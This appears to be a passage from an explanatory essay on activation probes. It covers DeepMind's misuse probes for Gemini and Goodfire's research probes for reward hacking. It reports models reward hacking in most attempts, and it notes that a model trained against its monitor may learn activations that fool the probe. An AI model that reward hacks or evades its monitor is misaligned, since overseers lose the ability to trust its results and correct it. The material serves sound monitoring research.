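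### Probes in production

Google DeepMind now uses activation probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse, not factual errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the deployed probes.

They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. The first weight is the largest because attacks are rare, so even a low false positive rate on ordinary traffic can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. The probe they selected for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. It missed 42% of attacks that another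 model had disguised as part of a story.

Very long prompts caused the greatest difficulty. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens caught them all but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe, which uses the highest average score over any window of ten tokens, missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. The same choice arises when a monitor for factual errors has to give a long answer a single score.

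Kramár and colleagues also tested a system that accepts the probe's decision when the score is very high or very low and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

A similar arrangement could reduce the compute needed for fact-checking, but the second stage would need more than another reading of the text. Gemini can often recognise a request for an attack from the prompt alone, but checking a composer's birthplace requires a model that can recall the fact correctly or look it up.

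The research company Goodfire has built probes for another property, reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that these probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed. Goodfire presents the probes as a way to monitor models in real time, but as research results, not a system in production.

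Errors were also far more common in Goodfire's setting than they should be in a good factual assistant. Three leading open models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of attempts on three sets of agent tasks. At those rates, even if a detector caught only 70% of cases and had a 10% false positive rate, at least 87.5% of its warnings would be correct.

Goodfire hopes monitoring will also help prevent models from learning to reward hack during training. But training a model directly against its monitor can make the readings less reliable, because the model may learn to produce activations that the probe scores as safe without changing its behavior.
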